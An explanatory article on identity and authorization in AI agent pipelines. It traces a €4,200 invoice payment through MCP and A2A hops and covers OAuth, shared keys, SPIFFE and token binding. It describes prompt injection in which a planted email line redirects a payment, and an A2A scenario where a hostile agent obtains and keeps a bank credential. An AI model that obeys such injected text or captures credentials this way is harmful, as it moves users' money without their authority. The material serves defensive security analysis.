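# Authenticating Users and AI Agents Across Chains of Tool Calls and Other Agents

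## The parties, credentials and messages in an agent pipeline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through software tools or other agents. People use agents to search files, answer customers, write code and pay bills. To do such a job, an agent often sends a request to a tool, or hands part of the work to an agent that another company runs, and that agent calls tools of its own. Authentication across such a chain means establishing, at every step, who started the request, which program is calling now, and whether any stored information the step relies on belongs to them.

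Most of the security methods used in an agent pipeline, including logins, access tokens and permission checks, predate language models, and the standards for agents reuse them almost unchanged. But the chain of calls is longer than the ones they were developed for, and the program in the middle of it behaves less predictably.

### One invoice, four hops

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant, which is an agent, to pay a supplier's invoice of €4,200. The assistant finds the invoice in the employee's mailbox through a tool server, which is software that offers mailbox functions to agents. It then hands the payment to a finance agent run by a different company, and the finance agent calls a payment tool at the bank. Each step from a caller to the next agent or tool is a hop, and this request has four.

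1. *Employee to assistant.* A typed sentence arrives, along with a login from the company's sign-on system. The assistant can check the login. It has to take on trust that the person at the keyboard is still the person who logged in that morning, and it has to work out which invoice the sentence means.
2. *Assistant to mailbox tool server.* A tool call arrives: a structured request, such as a search for messages from this supplier, with a credential attached. The server can check the credential. It never receives the employee's sentence, so it can't tell whether the employee wanted this search. The reply needs trust too, because the assistant gets back the text of an email that may or may not come from the supplier.
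3. *Assistant to finance agent.* A task arrives: pay €4,200 to this account, against this invoice number. The credential that comes with it shows, at best, that the assistant belongs to a customer. The finance company has never dealt with the employee or seen the email. It has only the assistant's word that an employee asked, that this employee may approve such a sum, and that the account number matches the invoice.
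4. *Finance agent to the bank's payment tool.* A payment order arrives with the finance agent's credential. The bank can establish that it does business with the finance agent. Everything earlier is hearsay.

So the bank, which actually moves the money, has the least evidence about who wanted it moved.

### Words for who is asking and what they may do

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose identity others can establish and to whom they can attribute authority. The employee who started the request is the original principal here. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent (here, the employer), the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. It separates the organisation from the user and notes that a user may ask for something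 the organisation's policy forbids.

Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorization determines what that party may do. If the employer lets this employee approve invoices only up to €1,000, the €4,200 payment should fail even if a valid login proves who is asking for it.

One party can act for another by delegation or by impersonation. Under delegation, the finance agent acts under its own recorded identity, and the bank's log shows both the agent and the employee. Under impersonation, the log shows only the employee. South (2025) warned in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, that agents often act in ways nobody can distinguish from the user's own actions. If a payment goes wrong under impersonation, the log attributes it to an employee who may never have seen it.

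A credential is what a caller presents as evidence of its identity or permission. The most common kind on the web is the bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it, so anyone who copies one from a log file can use it until it expires. A sender-constrained token works only if the caller also proves that it has the rightful holder's secret key.

Tokens are often limited by scope and audience. A token's scope is the list of actions it permits, such as reading mail but not deleting it. Its audience is the service that should accept it, and every other service should reject it.

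A session is a series of exchanges that a system treats as belonging together. Session state is the information the system keeps between steps and relies on later, such as the conversation so far, an approval somebody gave, or the number of a task in progress. If the finance agent stores "approved" next to a task number, the next step depends on that record belonging to the right employee and invoice.

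### A plain OAuth grant

OAuth, the standard behind the screen where you approve an application's access to your calendar, combines most of these ideas. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines it as a way for a third-party application to get limited access to a web service, typically on behalf of the person who owns the data stored there. That person grants access without giving the application a password.

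*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows one grant from start to finish, using the example of a desktop assistant that fetches a board presentation from a company file store. The steps are the same for the mailbox in the invoice example.

The assistant first asks the mailbox server for mail without a token. The server rejects the request and returns the address of a short document that names the authorization server it trusts. An authorization server signs people in and issues tokens, while the mailbox server only checks them. Dissanayaka attributes a good deal of muddled reasoning to people confusing the two roles.

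Next the assistant opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. It asks for permission to read mail and names the mailbox server as the place it will use that permission. The employee signs in to the authorization server, reads the request, and agrees. The browser carries a one-time code back to the assistant, which exchanges it for an access token. The assistant must also reveal a random value whose hash it sent at the start, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it to get a token.

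The assistant repeats its request with the token attached. The mailbox server checks that an authority it trusts issued the token, that the token hasn't expired, that its audience is this server, and that its scope covers reading. Then it returns the mail. If the assistant later tries to delete a message, the server again refuses, returning an error that identifies the missing permission, and the assistant must request broader access.

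This works very well with only one user, one application and one service, because a single token holds all the information the service needs. The employee was present and saw the limits, the application that asked for access is the one that calls the service, and the service that reads the token is the one the employee saw named.

The guarantee weakens if any of those conditions is missing. South's white paper judged that OAuth works well for agents inside a single trust domain, roughly one organisation's systems under one authority, while the user waits for the result. It was less confident about work that crosses organisations or continues after the user has left. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed the main standards and reached much the same conclusion, that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well but has no provision for a chain of them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization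 in MCP 2026-07-28*, is less concerned, noting that companies have run long background jobs on OAuth for years and that refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without the user, exist for that purpose. That is a fair point about duration, but it doesn't help much with the invoice, where the employee has consented to an assistant reading mail and the grant doesn't mention a finance company or a bank.

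### What MCP and A2A do

Two open standards carry most of the messages in a pipeline like this one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. In the invoice example, MCP would normally carry the second and fourth hops, and A2A the third.

MCP is the more widely used protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it announced its July 2026 version. The assistant application acts as the host and runs a separate client for each tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs. This helps privacy, but it also means the mailbox server can't compare a search with what the employee asked for.

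Authorization in MCP is optional. For servers that use it and that the client reaches over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send a bearer token with every request. The server must check that the token's audience is that server, and it may neither accept nor pass along any other token. So if the mailbox server has to fetch the mail from a separate provider, it can't forward the assistant's token and needs its own credential for that step. According to South's 2025 white paper, MCP had not fully standardised this step, and developers often built it themselves.

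The July version also removes the sessions that were built into earlier versions of the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that keeps state between calls now issues a handle, an identifier that the caller passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The language model can read the handle and carry it from one tool to another. This is convenient for developers, but each server has to check that whoever presents a handle has a right to the state it identifies.

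In A2A, by contrast, the caller cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a public file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with its own number and a state such as working, completed or waiting for authorization. Messages carry the conversation, and artifacts are the results. To get the invoice paid, the assistant would read the finance agent's card, send a message asking for the payment, receive a task number, and watch the task until a receipt came back.

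MCP and A2A complement each other, with little overlap. A2A's own explanation uses the example of a car repair shop staffed by agents, where the mechanic uses MCP to operate the diagnostic scanner and the lift, and A2A to talk to the parts supplier. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, draws on experience at Eon, a cloud data company, to offer a sharper test based on who decides what the answer means. A tool server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, whereas a remote agent interprets the data itself. By this test, the mailbox server only returns emails, and the assistant picks out the invoice. The finance agent decides how to pay that invoice, so the assistant's company is trusting it with much more.

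A2A is also the younger standard. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). It moved to that foundation in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation already housed MCP. A2A itself does not cover authority to pay, so Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it with a separate Agent Payments Protocol.

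Neither standard establishes who the original principal is. The A2A project's 2025 documentation says that user and client identity belong in the credentials of the surrounding web request, not in the protocol's messages. Schifter found that the later version still had no proper place to name the person asking. If a question is sent without that name, the remote agent answers it as one generic service account. After several hops, the record can lose any trace of which employee asked.

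### The confused deputy

A chain can do the wrong thing even when every party in it is who it claims to be. The classic account is Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler in a directory named SYSX. To let it record which language features people used in a statistics file there, the engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file named BILL, and one day a user supplied that name for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

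Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fall short. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but someone with proper access might legitimately want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own permission or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two permissions. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

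Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The company authorized it to write statistics, and the user authorized it to write debugging output. The term "confused deputy" therefore describes a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can misuse. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

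Better authentication would not have protected the billing file, because the operating system had correctly identified the program making the request, and that program had permission. A finance agent with the right to move its customers' money is in a similar position, but far more people can send it requests.

### Where agents strain the older model

Hardy's compiler was a simple program, whereas an agent works in a loop with a language model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the body that publishes internet standards, describes this loop. The agent program sends the model its available context: the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the results of earlier calls. The model's output selects a tool. The agent calls the tool, adds the result to the context, and repeats the process until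 the job is finished. Three features of this loop cause problems for permission systems.

A language model receives instructions and data as text in the same context. Tymshare's compiler had a separate slot for file names, and nothing a user typed there could change the compiler's purpose. But the assistant receives the employee's request and the supplier's email as the same kind of text, so an email containing the line "our bank details have changed, use this account" can change where the payment goes. Security researchers call this prompt injection when an attacker plants the text. Surapani and colleagues describe an inbox as both something to protect and a source of hostile instructions, and they treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content uses the user's authority. Telling the assistant to ignore all requests in emails would not work, because an invoice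 is a request for money that the assistant is supposed to act on.

The model also chooses its calls at run time. In an ordinary application, a developer decides in advance what each button does, so a click is fairly clear evidence of what the user wanted. South's white paper contrasts this with an agent that must work out its permissions from a user's scanned invoice and spoken command. OAuth records the employee's consent once, when access is granted, but Dissanayaka notes that the agent may then make hundreds of calls the employee never pictured. Identity checks can't close this gap, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. Surapani and colleagues therefore want permissions checked at each tool call. That looks right for payments, but it leaves open how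 to determine what the employee meant.

Finally, an agent can start further agents or call ones it finds. Kasselman and colleagues mention that what looks like a tool may itself be another agent. The assistant's developers might connect a payment tool and never learn that it uses a second language model, which chooses its own calls to systems they haven't reviewed. Each new agent needs some authority to do its part, and somebody has to decide how much to give it and record who gave it.

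Current practice is far from that. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed password for software. When several agents use the same one, the bank at the end of the chain can't tell which agent is calling or which employee asked for the payment.

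## Mapping the chain and finding where identity is lost

A reviewer can find many of these weaknesses before testing anything by listing every hop and noting what the receiving system can verify for itself.

Configuration files and logs are a better starting point for finding all the hops than the architecture diagram, which tends to leave some out. The mailbox tool server may fetch its mail from a separate provider, which adds a hop, and a payment tool may contain a second agent. Many companies also have no list of their agents to work from. Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Fewer than a quarter of their organisations keep a list of the agents they run, and 9% have a process for retiring one, according to *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026). The Cloud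 Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 21% of organisations maintain a real-time registry of their agents.

For each hop, the reviewer records six things:

1. The original principal, who started the request.
2. The immediate caller, which is the program that sent this particular message.
3. The credential that came with it, and whether other programs hold the same one.
4. The credential's audience.
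5. The credential's scope, meaning everything it permits, however little the task needs.
6. The component that would refuse a bad request. This has to be software outside the language model, which security engineers call a policy enforcement point.

Only facts the receiver can verify belong in the table. If the finance agent knows the employee's name because the assistant typed it into a message, the entry for the original principal is still a gap, since a hijacked assistant could type any name.

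Here is the table for the invoice, assuming a fairly ordinary setup where the employer's agents share one API key at the finance company.

| Hop | Original principal | Immediate caller | Credential | Audience | Scope | Enforcing component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee to assistant | The employee | The employee | Company login | The assistant | Gap: everything the employee may do | Sign-on system, for the login. Gap: nothing checks the employee's approval limit |
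| 2. Assistant to mailbox tool server | The employee, who granted access | The assistant | Bearer token | The mailbox server | Gap: all mail, to find one invoice | The mailbox server |
| 3. Assistant to finance agent | Gap: unknown | Gap: some program at the employer | Shared API key | The finance company | Gap: any payment from the employer's account | Gap: the finance agent's own model |
| 4. Finance agent to bank's payment tool | Gap: unknown | The finance agent | Access token | The bank's payment tool | Gap: any payment for any customer | The bank's tool server, for the token only |

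The employee's identity stays verifiable for two hops, then disappears at the third, where the request leaves the company and starts to involve money. The finance agent can't give the bank a verifiable name because it never received one, so the third hop has to be fixed before the fourth.

Every row has a gap in scope. Nobody issued a credential specifically for paying this supplier €4,200, so each party works under a broader permission that happens to include it. An assistant that can read too much mail may leak it, but the gap at the third hop is more serious and needs attention first, because any program with the shared key can ask for any payment and a language model decides whether to make it.

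### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Companies share keys among agents mostly to avoid administrative work. For an agent to call a partner's agent under its own identity, somebody has to register the calling agent with the partner's authorization server, exchange a secret and manage that secret from then on. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, points out that this work has to be repeated for every agent and every partner. Using one key for everything takes much less work, but if an agent misbehaves, the finance company can't cut it off without cutting off all the others.

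Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations use shared API keys and 21.9% have separate agent identities. Their figures come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, an industry report by Gravitee, which sells API management software.

Two other surveys allow a rough check. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% said their organisation uses a shared or generic service account for agents, 36% that it gives an agent its own dedicated identity, and 31% that it lets agents operate under a human user's identity. The answers overlap because many organisations do several of these at once. In Postman's much larger survey, three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, about a third give every agent its own identity, and about four in ten hadn't worked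 out how agent identity should function.

All of these surveys have commercial interests behind them. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions, and Postman and Gravitee also have products to sell. The questions differ too, but the estimates are fairly close. Between 30% and 46% share credentials, and between 22% and 36% give agents their own identities, so a reviewer will probably find shared keys often.

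Good organisation doesn't seem to stop agents from sharing credentials. Postman found that companies that call themselves "API-first", meaning that they design an API before the software around it, are more likely to keep an inventory of agents and name an owner for each one. They are also more likely to let agents share ordinary credentials (43.2%, against 23.0% of companies that aren't API-first at all). Pogorelec notes that API-first companies run many more agents, and that Postman claims only a correlation. The API-first respondents also include a larger share of executives, who may not know what their teams do day to day.

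The gap is easier to miss when an agent impersonates a person by using their login. If the assistant logs in to the finance company's website with the employee's password, the table looks complete, but it lists the employee as both original principal and immediate caller when the immediate caller was the assistant. This confusion appears to be widespread, as most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

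A borrowed login also gives the assistant too much access. The assistant can do everything the employee can, including using permissions the employee has forgotten about. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 18% of respondents said they base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions, and nearly three-quarters agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

### Identity that ends with the connection

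A company that gives each agent its own credential can still lose the employee's identity at the next hop, because many systems identify only the two machines on each connection. They usually do this with mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites, and in the mutual version both ends present certificates that identify the machine or program.

But a request seldom travels over one connection. The assistant's message may reach a gateway at the finance company, which decrypts it and opens a new connection to the finance agent. The finance agent then opens another to the bank. Otsuka and colleagues point out that systems beyond the first one that ends a TLS connection cannot see the original caller. The bank receives a valid certificate from the finance company, but not the assistant's valid certificate, which was presented only to the gateway.

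A2A has this limit by design, because it leaves identity to the web connection. This lets companies reuse their existing login systems, and no identity information is lost over a single hop. But in a chain of three agents, each one can identify only the agents it connects to directly.

A2A messages also lack a field that names the operation. An MCP call names its tool, so software at the mailbox server can allow "search" and refuse "delete". AGNTCY explains that an A2A caller can't formally state which of the other agent's skills it wants, so the receiving agent works this out from the text. A gateway in front of the finance agent therefore can't apply a rule such as "this customer may request quotes but not payments". The companies could agree on an extra field, but AGNTCY warns that the receiver should treat it as untrusted. The field may narrow what the caller can already do but must never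 widen it.

### One login, every tool

The mailbox hop looked healthy in the table, but the entry for its scope depends on how the tool server treats a caller after login. Otsuka and colleagues list six authorization failures in MCP, crediting them mainly to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance:

1. MCP has no authentication for individual tools. An agent that logs in to the mailbox server can use every tool there, including any that send or delete mail.
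2. The tools share the server's own privileges, so a call that looks harmless can lead to a sensitive action. This is the confused deputy again.
3. One server concentrates the permissions of all its tools, and an attacker who takes it over gets all of them.
4. Each tool keeps a separate log, and no single trail links the employee's request to the calls that followed.
5. The server shows the agent tools that it should never use. Text planted in an email can then steer the agent toward them.
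6. A tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it.

The first item isn't always true under MCP, since a server can require a separate scope for deleting mail. But the server's developer has to set that up, so a reviewer who hasn't seen it working should record the token's scope as including every tool on the server. The sixth item is harder to fix within a single server, because the mailbox server could log each search perfectly and its logs would still contain no evidence that the search was related to an invoice.

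Otsuka and colleagues published this list in April 2026, three months before MCP's July revision. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines the revised authorization rules and still finds no mechanism for narrowing authority at each hop and no record of delegation from one agent to another.

Live servers often fall short of the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that over 40% exposed tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

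### Eleven weaknesses in A2A

The hop carried by A2A has the most gaps, so it matters whether they come from careless companies or from the standard itself. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies version 1.0.0 and assumes that every party, including the attacker, follows all mandatory and recommended rules and turns on every optional safeguard. The attacker has a valid login and sends only messages that the protocol permits. Any attack that still works must therefore come from something the standard fails to require.

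The researchers turned the specification into a state machine, a map of every state an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. They used language models to break the text into 929 formal statements, of which 283 contained enough detail about state changes to be useful. From these they built six maps, one for each stage from finding an agent to finishing a task, and merged them into one with 37 states and 76 transitions. People checked the results between stages.

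The models then searched the map for problems, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. A candidate counted as a weakness only if it included a path through the map that compliant parties could follow, a security goal in the specification that the path violates, and a missing mechanism that allows the violation.

Five searches produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one. Three authors reviewed the other 16, removed a duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. That left 11 confirmed weaknesses among 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a map, and all nine attacks it proposed failed the same checks.

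Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 73.3%, the score comes to 84.6% only if recall is 100%, which assumes that A2A has no weaknesses beyond those in the candidate list. Nobody knows whether that is true. The team also tried its mapping method on 14 protocols whose state machines were already known, and it recovered 210 of 297 transitions, so the A2A map could easily be missing some too. The count of eleven weaknesses is better read as a minimum, and it rests on the judgement of the people who built the tool.

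Four of the weaknesses arise while a task is running and four while it is paused for input or permission. Some are mainly a nuisance, such as paused tasks that never time out or agents that wait for one another in a circle. Others are more serious, including one that lets a client enter another client's conversation and one that lets agents advertise skills they don't have.

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about only the two findings they considered most severe, the intrusion into another client's conversation and the loss of identity across several hops. They write that the project's technical steering committee responded and that they are working with it on the specification. They don't report what the committee said or whether it accepted either finding.

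### An approval request with no sender

Losing identity is most dangerous when an agent deep in the chain needs more authority. A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization, and each agent above it can pause its own task in turn until the request reaches a person. In the invoice example, this can go wrong if an attacker controls the finance agent, which passes the payment to a settlement agent at a third company.

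1. The employee logs in to the assistant and asks it to pay the invoice.
2. The assistant sends the task to the finance agent under the assistant's own credentials. The employee's identity goes no further.
3. The finance agent hands the task to the settlement agent, which needs a credential for the employer's bank account. The settlement agent pauses and reports that it requires authorization.
4. The finance agent and then the assistant pause as well. The signal that passes between them has no field for the original principal, the chain of agents, or the agent that raised the request.
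5. The employee sees a request that seems to come from the assistant, trusts it, and gets the credential from the bank. The bank knows nothing about the chain either.
6. The credential travels back down through the finance agent, which keeps a copy to use again later.

Every message here follows the rules, but the employee can't tell who wants access to the account, how many companies are in between, or even whether a settlement agent exists.

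Lotfi and colleagues checked this finding with a formal model, a description precise enough for a program to search for sequences that break a stated rule. The program found such a sequence when the model included only A2A's existing protections. It found none after they added their proposed fix, a signed record of the originator and the chain that would have to accompany every authorization request. They also want any resulting credential to work only for its intended holder and service, so that the finance agent's copy would be useless.

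AGNTCY is much more positive about the same feature. In its account, the person at the top sees both their original goal and the specific action now awaiting approval, and needs both to judge the request. That's a good argument for pausing, but in AGNTCY's example the action appears as a sentence of ordinary text, which an attacker may have written if the chain is hostile.

AGNTCY also says that A2A deliberately leaves the meaning of an approval to implementers. The current working draft states that the protocol doesn't define what an authorization covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, and that agents must not treat the pause itself as permission for anything. Lotfi and colleagues decided at the outset that vaguely leaving a matter to implementers doesn't count as a deliberate exclusion, so some of this dispute is about what counts as a vulnerability.

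The two sides agree on most of the facts. AGNTCY, which promotes its own identity service, acknowledges that nobody has yet standardised a credential bound to a single A2A task, and that its service doesn't issue one. Lotfi and colleagues make the stronger argument about where a solution belongs. The employer can't repair this chain alone, because a record of who asked is useful only if the finance company and everyone after it pass it on intact. In the meantime, the assistant knows which agent it gave the task to, so showing the employee "the finance company's agent is asking for this" would be a small improvement that needs no new standard.

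### Frameworks that leave the check to the developer

The last column of the hop table still needs the name of something that can refuse an action. The agent framework, the software library that runs the loop between the model and its tools, may be the wrong entry. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with MCP's authorization rules.

They set a strict standard by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, then asking whether the agent can still exceed the authority that somebody explicitly gave it. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

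They derive eight requirements from these. Every action should trace back to a person's grant, and authority should only shrink as it passes down the chain. Credentials should be tied to their holder and expire quickly, keys should change automatically, and cancelled permissions should stop working promptly everywhere. There should be a log that nobody can alter undetected. Above all, software outside the model should make the decisions.

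| System | How they examined it | Confused deputy | Stolen token | Excess permissions | Compromised sub-agent | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | None |
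| MCP, July 2026 rules | Read the specification | Vulnerable | Partly protected | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | One fully, five partly |

MCP does better mainly because it ties each token to one server, so a stolen token can't be used at another. The one requirement it meets in full is short-lived credentials. The MCP results are the least reliable, because a second table in the same paper gives MCP different ratings on changing keys, cancelling permissions and keeping logs. Dantuluri and Sundi advise readers to check the MCP entries against the current specification.

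The LangGraph test replaced the language model with a script that made calls outside the agent's task, and LangGraph carried them out. This is a sensible way to test whether anything blocks a bad call, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would make one. Dantuluri and Sundi also built a "default runtime", which fails against all four threats. That result adds little, because they designed the runtime to pass one broad credential to everybody and let the model decide what to allow.

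They also have a commercial interest. Both work for VotalAI, which sells an agent security product called LLM Shield, and their paper presents a broker, a checkpoint between agents and tools, that blocks all four threats. But an audit by Mellafe Zuvic offers some independent support. It found that LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit can all limit which tools an agent may use, but by default none of them checks the values in each call before carrying it out. In the invoice example, they would check whether the finance agent may use the payment tool, but not the amount or the account number.

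Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorization system. A developer can put a proper check in front of the payment tool and still use LangGraph for everything else, so "vulnerable" describes the default setup, not every product built on these frameworks. But if the finance company's developers assumed that the framework would check payments and added no check themselves, the correct entry for the enforcing component in the company's table is "none".

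## Establishing which agent or tool is calling

Even a well-written payment check depends on identifying whose payment it is. With the shared API key, the finance company can tell only that some program at the employer sent the request. Replacing that key starts with deciding what to identify, because one AI agent has several identities.

### Model, agent, program and grant

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity and argue that mixing them up leads people to the wrong fix.

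The *model* is the trained artifact, mainly its weights. Thousands of unrelated products may use the same model, so the finance company learns almost nothing about the caller from the model's name. Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a document covering its training data, intended uses and test results. No cryptographic link connects that document to the model currently answering requests.

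The *configured agent*, which the employer calls "our assistant", is the model plus its standing instructions, tools and credentials. A hash of the instructions, or a signed agent card, can show which configuration somebody published. Neither can show that the configuration still determines what the agent does, since text in an email can redirect the agent without changing its instructions. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity weaknesses at this level.

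The *running program*, which engineers call a workload, is one process on one machine. The employer may run thousands of copies of the assistant at once. A workload credential shows that the caller is one of those copies, but not what it will do next.

The *delegated grant* is permission that somebody gave, such as the token for reading the employee's mail. It proves that an authorization server allowed certain actions on the employee's behalf, but not that the employee wants this particular search.

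Which level matters depends on the purpose. To cut off one misbehaving assistant, the finance company has to recognise the configured agent. To investigate a break-in, it may need to know which running copy sent the payment, because an attacker may have taken over only one. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The meeting led Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, to ask why anyone wants to identify agents and how this affects the people the agents act for. An identifier that follows one employee's assistant from service to service also lets those services track the employee.

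### Choosing a credential

Designers mostly choose among four kinds of credential, and they differ most in what a thief would need to steal.

| Credential | What the receiver learns | What an impostor needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has the key | The key | Replacing it by hand after a leak |
| Registered OAuth client | An authorization server issued a token to this client | The token, unless it is tied to a secret key | Registering with each partner |
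| SPIFFE workload identity | A program with known properties is running on a known machine | The program's secret key, or control of the program | Running an issuing service that partners trust |
| Signed A2A agent card | Who published the description | Nothing, since anyone can copy the card | Looking after the signing key |

API keys are the weakest choice. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from NIST, the US government's standards agency, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that a static key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program holding it can make the call. Keys also give broad access, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Giving each agent its own key is still an improvement, because the finance company could then cancel only the assistant's key.

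With OAuth, the authorization server keeps a record of each client application and can limit its tokens by scope and audience. How reliably the server can identify a client depends on whether the client can keep a secret. An assistant on the employer's own servers can hold a private key and use it to authenticate whenever it requests a token. A desktop application can't rely on a secret built into the download, since anyone with a copy can extract it. Its client ID therefore doesn't prove which application is calling, and the authorization server has to rely on other checks.

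An agent card mostly identifies the agent that receives a task. The assistant reads the finance agent's card before sending the invoice, and a valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key published the card and that nobody altered it. But cards are public, so a caller can't prove its identity by presenting one.

For the invoice, a sensible arrangement is to identify the assistant inside the company through SPIFFE and register it with the finance company as an OAuth client with its own private key. The finance company can then identify the caller and limit its token without having to run the employer's identity system.

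### How SPIFFE issues an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving running programs short-lived credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE the most mature option for authenticating agents.

It solves an awkward problem. A program that has to log in to receive its credential needs another credential for the login, and somebody has to store that one somewhere. SPIRE avoids this by having trusted software on the same machine inspect the program from outside. For the assistant, the process goes like this:

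1. An administrator registers the assistant with the company's SPIRE server. The entry contains a name for the assistant and the properties a program must have to receive that name, such as running under a particular service account, from a container image with a particular hash.
2. Each machine runs a small helper program. (SPIRE's documentation calls it an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.) When the helper starts, it proves which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. The server checks this and gives the helper a certificate of its own.
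3. The server sends the helper the entries that apply to its machine. For each one, the helper creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and the server signs a certificate that joins the public key to the registered name.
4. The assistant starts up and asks the helper for its identity over a connection that only programs on that machine can use. It presents no password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and looks up that process's account, container and image.
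6. If these match the entry, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key, along with the public keys for checking other programs' certificates. If they don't match, the assistant gets nothing.
7. The certificate expires, by default after an hour, and the helper supplies a new one before then.

SPIFFE can also issue the identity as a signed token instead of a certificate, which is useful when a gateway sits between the two programs.

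The finance company won't accept these certificates automatically, because the employer's server signed them. The two companies first have to exchange public keys, which SPIFFE calls federation. The finance company can then replace "some program at the employer" in its table with the assistant's registered name. It still depends on the employer to register agents carefully in step 1. If an administrator registers ten different agents under one name, the finance company can't tell them apart, just as with a shared key, despite the extra setup.

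The inspection in step 5 also covers less of an AI agent than of an ordinary program. The container image holds the loop that calls the model, but the model often runs at another company, and the standing instructions may come from a database that people edit every week. Both can change without changing the image's hash.

SPIFFE doesn't settle permissions either, so the finance company still has to decide whether the assistant may ask for €4,200.

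### Making a stolen token useless

Someone might copy the assistant's access token for the finance company from a log file. Either mutual TLS or DPoP can make the copy useless by tying the token to a private key that never appears in the log.

Under mutual TLS, the assistant and the finance company each sign a record of the opening exchange with the private key that matches their certificate, so a copied certificate can't be used without the key. To protect the token as well, the authorization server puts a hash of the assistant's certificate in the token it issues. The finance company compares that hash with the certificate on the connection. The thief can send the token but can't open a connection with the assistant's certificate, so the finance company refuses the request.

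A SPIFFE certificate changes about once an hour. A token that contains the old certificate's hash stops working on connections that use the new one, so the assistant has to fetch new tokens at least that often.

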